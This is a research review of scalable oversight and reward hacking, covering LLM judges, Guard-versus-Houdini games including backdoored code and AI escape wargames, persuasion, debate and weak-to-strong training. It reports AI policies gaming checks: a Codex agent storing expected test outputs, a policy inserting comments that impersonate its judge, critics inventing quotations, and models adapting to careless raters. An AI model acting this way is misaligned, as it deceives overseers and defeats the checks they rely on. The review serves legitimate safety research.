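In Gupta and Joshi's study, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to mathematics problems, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' mistakes didn't come from a separate, harder set.

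The researchers' examples suggest why. A weak model often contradicts itself, which gives the judge an easy reason to reject the answer. A strong model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution is well organised but wrong. When another model looked for surface errors such as contradictions, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

Nobody had trained these models to please the judges, so the figures describe plain mistakes. In the formula, f rises from 0.32 for the weaker model to 0.83 for the stronger one. At 0.83, a policy trained against this judge would gain little from misleading it, because m can exceed f by at most 0.17. The policy would also gain little from getting better, because even if the judge accepted every correct answer, t − f would be only 0.17, compared with 0.68 for the weaker model.

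Harder problems cause a different kind of error. The judges often solved a problem themselves and compared their answer with the one given. As the problems got harder, the judges' own answers were more often wrong, and they rejected right answers that didn't match. Gupta and Joshi report that wrongful rejections rose from 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems to 49% on the hardest.

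This could create an exploitable error. Suppose the right answer is 15 but the judge works the problem out itself and gets 12. It would then pass a policy that answers 12 and fail one that answers 15. A policy more capable than its judge could therefore get more reward by predicting the judge's answer than by giving the correct one, much as the human simulator did in the SmartVault example. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any policies, so their results don't show whether one would learn to do this.

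A better judge did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of a judge's success rates on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was only slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter judge.

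Almost all published error rates for judges come from fixed sets of answers like these. Gupta and Joshi suspect that such tests understate how often a policy in training produces exploitable false positives, but they add that no one has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

### Games between a Guard and a Houdini

Real supervision can involve questioning, monitoring and argument, which give a judge more chances to notice a problem than reading a single answer does. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied four such settings as games in which a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini tries to get past it.

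They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one it loses. They gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who benefits from greater general ability | Projected Guard success at a 400-point gap |
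|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Mainly Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Mainly Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played scenario | Mainly Guards | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in Debate, so a success rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The success rates are projections from lines fitted to the ratings. They also depend on people being able to divide the gap into the best number of steps, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the projected 10% success rate for that game is much worse than anything the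 researchers observed.

The fitted lines are more informative than the projections. In three of the four games, general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis, so supervision should get easier if both improve together. A low success rate at a 400-point gap may not be caused by the gap, since a game can be hard for the Guard even against an equal opponent.

Backdoor Code is the exception. A Houdini had to add a flaw that passed the program's original tests, gave a wrong result on an input the Houdini had chosen, and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their flaws worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to fool the Guard. Greater skill therefore made disguises more common without raising m, at least in this game. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary mistakes in mathematics, where stronger models' errors were harder to spot.

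The researchers told the models to play these roles, so the games don't show whether training would make a policy deceptive. The Wargames result also depends on another model, which narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped.

### What persuades people

When raters can't check an answer, a model may only need to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who argue well. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat about a neutral subject.

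The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more. Most of the debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

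When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human speed and length, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

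A policy can easily control the number of claims in an answer, and the medical policies trained on rubrics had already learned to write longer answers with more false claims. The persuasion study supports the idea that m can be high when a rater cannot check. It doesn't show that m rises with capability, because it compared AI systems with people, not stronger models with weaker ones. If speed and volume explain most of the AI systems' advantage, a weaker model that wrote just as much might be nearly as persuasive.

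The participants also had a different task from raters. They were giving an opinion on a policy, which has no answer key, and nobody asked them to look for errors. Persuading people doesn't always mislead them either, since some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the people they competed with.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would offer little protection in training, where a rater's verdict counts as soon as they give it.

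### Larger policies against the same reward model

None of these studies trained a policy against a rater. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did something close to it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold one.

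They tried policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. As training moved each policy away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. Both policies peaked at almost the same distance, though the researchers had thought the larger one might peak much sooner. The smaller reward model also overrated both policies' answers by nearly the same amount, judging by the gap between its score and the gold score.

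This is evidence against the idea that exploitation must grow with the size of the policy. But the larger policy started with better answers and improved less, and the smaller reward model overrated both policies by about the same amount, so a larger share of the larger policy's apparent improvement was false. For example, if a policy is overrated by one point, the false share is a third when it really improves by two points and half when it really improves by one.

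Gao and colleagues warn that they tried models of only two sizes, both too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Their set-up also leaves out the errors that matter most for human raters. The experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct, so it could detect only the smaller reward models' failures to imitate that model. They mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball as an example of what their method misses.

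Two later results also don't show exploitation growing with model size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined training directly on raters' choices and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar exploitation rates.

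Results from a newer test are more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Judges with 4 billion parameters chose the better story in each pair. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes for stories, provided the reference ratings.

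With the verdict-only judge, larger policies earned higher reference ratings. With the reasoning judge, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline much sooner, at about step 130, compared with about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but that they can't determine the cause from the ratings.

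The better result with the verdict-only judge is also uncertain, because the reference judge was a verdict-only model from the same family and may have had the same biases. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line at the point in training when they were rated highest. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge and chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42, close to chance.

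These runs also suggest that the size of the gap between policy and judge doesn't determine the outcome on its own. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained by a verdict-only judge half its size had the highest reference ratings. A 4-billion-parameter policy whose judge had 14 billion parameters had ratings almost as high.

### Stronger coding models and larger programs

Programs can be checked against a reference that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line program that reads a data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The researchers measured the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

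All the models passed nearly every visible test. Models with higher scores on the MMLU exam questions did better on the hidden tests and so had a smaller gap, although even the strongest models still had one. The smaller gap mostly reflects the rise in p, so it isn't good evidence that exploitation shrinks as models improve. When models pass almost all the visible tests, the gap is nearly the same as the failure rate on the hidden tests, so it shrinks whenever models make fewer mistakes, even if the remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

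Most of the gap also came from unfinished work rather than tricks. In one database program, grouping data and joining two tables each worked alone, but the program failed when a request needed both. It contained nothing meant to fool the tests, and it passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Deliberate tricks were rare, but one was extreme. OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because its visible score was higher.

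The gap was much larger on bigger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

This matters because developers can use a stronger model to attempt larger tasks, which may bring its success rate back down. Suppose the stronger policy from the first table, with m − f at 0.3, attempts tasks it gets right only 30% of the time. The gain from misleading its rater is then 0.21, three times the weaker policy's gain at the same success rate.

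### Why the studies seem to disagree

Which of two policies looks better can depend on what a researcher measures. In the invented example below, the stronger policy is far more accurate, but the rater has more trouble catching its mistakes.

| Measure | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 30% | 90% |
| Plain mistakes that the rater catches | 70% | 50% |
| Dressed-up mistakes that the rater catches | 60% | 20% |
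| Dressed-up mistakes that pass, as a share of all answers | 28% | 8% |
| Gain from dressing up | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Comparisons of fixed models, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, measure the second row and would show that supervision had become harder. A count of undetected mistakes among all answers would show that supervision had become safer, as SpecBench did for coding. Both would be correct, because the stronger policy gives users fewer bad answers, but the rater is less likely to catch any bad answer the policy does produce.

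Training runs show only the exploits a policy finds before the experiment ends, and it may find the most effective way to fool raters later or never. In the runs by Raychev and colleagues, a comparison at step 100 would have missed the largest policy's decline. Persuasion studies can estimate how strongly an answer affects people who don't check it, but not how often training would produce such an answer.

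Informal reports that larger models exploit their raters more are hard to interpret for the same reason. People tend to remember striking cases, and they may give a larger model harder tasks or examine its answers more closely. We can't tell from a count of such cases whether p, f or m has changed.

A direct test would train policies of several sizes against the same rater on the same questions, then use an answer key to measure how many mistakes each policy makes and how many of those mistakes the rater accepts. Wen and colleagues measured both with human raters before and after training, but only for models of one size. Repeating their experiment with larger policies, and giving every policy the full passage, would separate the effect of fewer mistakes from the effect of more convincing mistakes.

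## Can better checking remove the exploitable errors?

Developers who suspect that a policy is exploiting its rater might hope to find out without paying for any more checking. A training run already produces a large record of questions, answers, scores and changes to the policy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this record isn't enough on its own. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training with a checker.)

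### What a training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues sort a policy's answers into correct ones, wrong ones the checker accepts, and ones it rejects. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and never changes. The average reward is then the share of answers the checker accepts, correct or not.

Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 60% and 30% of those are wrong, 42% of all answers are correct. If 40% of the accepted answers are wrong instead, only 36% of all answers are correct, so the policy has become worse while earning more reward.

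Whether the wrong share grows depends on how different answers are connected inside the policy. They all depend on the same parameters, so making one kind of answer more likely also affects the others. For each group, there is a change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Call these changes g for correct answers, w for wrongly accepted ones and r for rejected ones, and let q be the wrong share of accepted answers. Under an idealised form of training with no sampling noise, q grows exactly when

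**(w − g)·(g − r) + q‖w − g‖² > 0.**

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It tends to increase with q, because a larger share of the rewarded answers are then wrong.

The simplest policy has three adjustable numbers, one for each group, and each group's probability is proportional to e raised to its number. The leakage is then −1 and the bias is 2q, so the wrong share grows only if it is already above one half. A policy whose answers share more features has a different threshold. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, a wrong share that started at 30% grew, and correct answers became more common for a while before declining. Correct answers declined throughout when the wrong share started at 50%,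 while reward and correctness rose together when it started at 10%.

Three impossibility results follow from training never using the truth about an accepted answer. Suppose a faulty checker accepts both 12 and 15 as answers to a question. Both earn the same reward, so the training record would be the same whichever was right. A monitor that sees only this record would raise the alarm just as often if every accepted answer were correct, so it can't detect whether any are wrong.

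Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't identify them either. For any accepted answer, any method of classifying it from the record is wrong at least half the time under some possible truth. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee that wrongly accepted answers become rarer without making correct ones rarer too, because the same adjustment would do harm if the right and wrong answers were swapped. This limit also applies to the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

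These results rule out guarantees, but a warning sign may still work in practice. The proofs assume that any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong is possible, while a person knows that a lone opening brace doesn't solve a problem. The proofs also keep the starting policy fixed while varying which answers are right. But a real language model has learned from human writing, which would probably have been different if the facts had been different, so its parameters may contain evidence about which answers are right.

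### Paying for the truth

Developers can add the missing information by auditing accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to calculate a change in the parameters that makes known wrong answers less likely. Applying that change directly can also make correct answers less likely, so they remove the part that would affect how fast acceptance grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, any probability that the remaining correction takes from wrong answers goes to correct ones.

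Their proof requires that audits cover every wrongly accepted answer the policy still produces, and that the correction outweigh the reward for those answers. They also tested partial audits on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker examined only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward.

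After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer during training, 97.2% of answers to new questions were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, the figure was 95.2%.

A quarter was probably enough because the wrong answers had so much in common. Discouraging some copied hints discourages copying in general. If the mistakes had little in common, like those that passed Zhang's leaky test suites, we would learn less about the rest from auditing one. Egashira and colleagues also found that occasional access to a perfect checker reduced the harm from planted errors, but in both experiments the correct answers were available for free.

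For hard-to-check tasks, audits take the most work. A run with 256 answers per step for 500 steps produces 128,000 answers. If the rater accepts half of them and developers audit a quarter of those, they need to do 16,000 audits. At an hour each, that is about eight years of full-time work for one person.

Cheaper ways to improve a checker can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote new tests to close gaps in software test suites, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. They also found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error, so a method that handles random errors well may fail when a policy learns to exploit the checker's errors.

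### Pointing out the flaws

A kind of help that takes fewer resources is a *critique*, in which a model points out possible flaws for the rater to confirm. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to model-written code in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that critiques have helped people in both settings, but that critics can invent problems. An invented problem may make a rater reject a good answer, which lowers t.

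Better checking can catch more mistakes and still make exploitation more rewarding. In the hard and poorly checked case from the first section, the rater accepted 50% of plain mistakes and 70% of dressed-up ones. Suppose a critic lowers these rates to 20% and 60%. The rater now catches more mistakes of both kinds, but dressing up a mistake raises its chance of acceptance by 40 points instead of 20. To reduce that gain, a critic has to lower the acceptance rate for dressed-up mistakes by more than it lowers the rate for plain ones.

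Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers they could check. One model proposed a solution and defended it. In some runs, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

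Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its false-negative rate hardly changed. Further rounds of argument after the first critique produced no measurable improvement.

The critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, critic and judge were about equally accurate. Those judges also checked answers much less often once a critic was involved, and summarised its objections as if they were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The solutions came from models that had not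 been trained against these judges, so the results show a fall in f but don't measure m.

### Debate with people and models as judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate* as a training method. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Most later experiments tested only whether a debate helps the judge, not whether debate works as a training method.

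In early experiments, whether debate helped depended on who had access to the evidence. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. Debate worked better in experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, where the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, which was a model, debate had no consistent benefit over having the judge answer directly. Debate can therefore help by giving the judge missing facts, but these studies are weaker evidence that it helps a judge who already has the facts and can't assess them.

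*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges who lacked expertise. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. About half of the judges began with a wrong general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

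Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions where guessing would give 50%. When a single model argued for one answer and replied to questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups of people whose votes were weighted differently did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate corrected some misconceptions, but individual judges still got more than two in five questions wrong.

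Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no statistical evidence of a real improvement.

Models were less consistent judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't reliably help. When copies of one model discussed a question, outnumbered judges that were right switched to a wrong answer more often than outnumbered judges that were wrong switched to the right one. The opposite happened in groups of different models, perhaps because their members shared fewer weaknesses.

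### Training against a critic

Training is a harder test, because the policy can learn what convinces the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model replaces the human rater. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't have the answer key and wasn't updated during training.

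In the ordinary runs, the policy wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the debate runs, the same policy also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's approval of the solution fell. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in separate runs that trained on it directly.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
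| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while reward kept rising, and the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The policy trained with debate didn't do this, and its accuracy held up much longer. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks.

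Debate used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so some of the delay in exploitation may come from slower training. Slower training explains the results of a further experiment less well. In that experiment, the judge was limited to fewer than 50 words and had no hidden reasoning. Adding a critique made this judge more robust, and letting the policy reply to the critique made it more robust still.

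The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

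They also tested whether a critic that knew the right verdict could convince the judge of it. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic can therefore close its knowledge gap with the policy and still fail to convince the judge.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated light training on 28 questions by sampling 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming and formal-proof questions, favouring the judge's preferred solutions lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic countered this, but favouring the critiques that did best with the judge made almost no further difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues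 found in preliminary runs that critics that didn't learn alongside the policy were no better than no critic.

The difference may come from how much the policy could change. Arcadia Alignment chose among answers to one question at a time, so its method couldn't produce a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. An untrained critic may catch enough of a policy's ordinary mistakes but miss more once the policy learns new ones.

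### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an honest, skilled critic may know that an argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this in debates between people about physics questions and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can divide a false argument into so many plausible steps that neither side knows which one is wrong.

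They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by picking some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none from X up to the square root of RSA-2048. (Every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root.) The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but can't tell which without locating the factor.

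Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater defending a wrong answer chooses a relevant claim with about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and uses it to support the answer. After the debater has done this many times, the argument probably rests on several false claims, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

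Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who examines 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Rejecting every long argument would also reject honest ones. If an honest argument depends on 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that every step is right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to remain sound despite a few.

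*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low. They repeat the process on the disputed claim until a person can judge what remains.

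In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of one half. These probabilities don't support the conclusion that both claims are true. The prover can't show that either probability is too high or too low without knowing where the factor is, so the estimator wins even though neither side has found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. An honest prover can win if it can break its claim into solvable parts in a *stable* way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. An honest estimator with about as much computation as a dishonest prover can win on average, whether or not the argument is stable. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the method rejects the answer. The 100-step argument is unstable because lowering confidence in each step from 99%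 to 98% reduces the chance that all are right from 37% to 13%. In the earlier formula, the method's protection against false positives comes with a lower t.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version's definition of stability. The corrected theorem describes the outcome of the game when both sides play well, but does not establish whether training would teach them to play well. It also assumes that human judgments of the smallest claims are correct. If people share a misconception about one of those claims, a debate that leads to it will reproduce their mistake. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win.

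### Learning something better than the ratings

Developers can try to train a model to make fewer errors than the ratings it learns from, instead of improving the ratings. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model avoided some of the weaker model's errors without seeing the right answers, but it copied others.

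Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, suggest that the difference depends on what is simplest to learn. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes scattered mistakes. A student model that already understands reviews can use that understanding to fit most of the labels, but the mistakes follow no simple rule. If the weak model instead always takes sarcasm literally, the student can learn that rule too. Burns and colleagues found that students recovered more of the correct answers if they first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, which fits this explanation.

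Weak-to-strong training offers the least protection against systematic errors. The student also learns from a fixed set of labels, so it may never encounter errors that would come up when training a policy with reinforcement learning.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris and colleagues propose describing the rater in each training example, for instance as having a strong political leaning or tending to accept whatever the user says. When people use the finished model, the description is of a better rater than any in the training data. They hope the model will have linked the raters' errors to their descriptions and will avoid those errors for the better rater.

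In the first of two experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on articles that all had a progressive or conservative slant, then asked it to write from opposing political viewpoints for an "unbiased" evaluator. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% with mismatched ones. The method undid only part of the harm from the slanted data, since the original model scored 82.0% with the same request, though it refused more often. The grading model was closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, which may have favoured some styles.

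The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Correcting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the rater was. The model also saw a description of how suggestible the rater was, and in the final test the description said the rater was not suggestible at all.

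| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Mismatched description | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct description | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct descriptions combines six runs that learned to respond to the description with three that kept agreeing with users much as the original model had.

The rewards also made the task easier than it may look. Honesty earned a higher reward than agreement whenever the suggestibility was below 1, and the model could tell from the description when that was the case. The final test extended a pattern that training had already rewarded. But real raters may share an error so widely that no available description is paired with honest feedback, and developers can't describe an error they haven't noticed.

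The method also teaches a model to adapt to its rater's weaknesses. In the second experiment, the trained model approved more wrong answers when the description implied a more permissive rater. A model that inferred from other clues that its rater was careless might do the same, even if the description specified a strict one. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use the method to optimise behaviour under weak oversight while leaving hidden faults in place.
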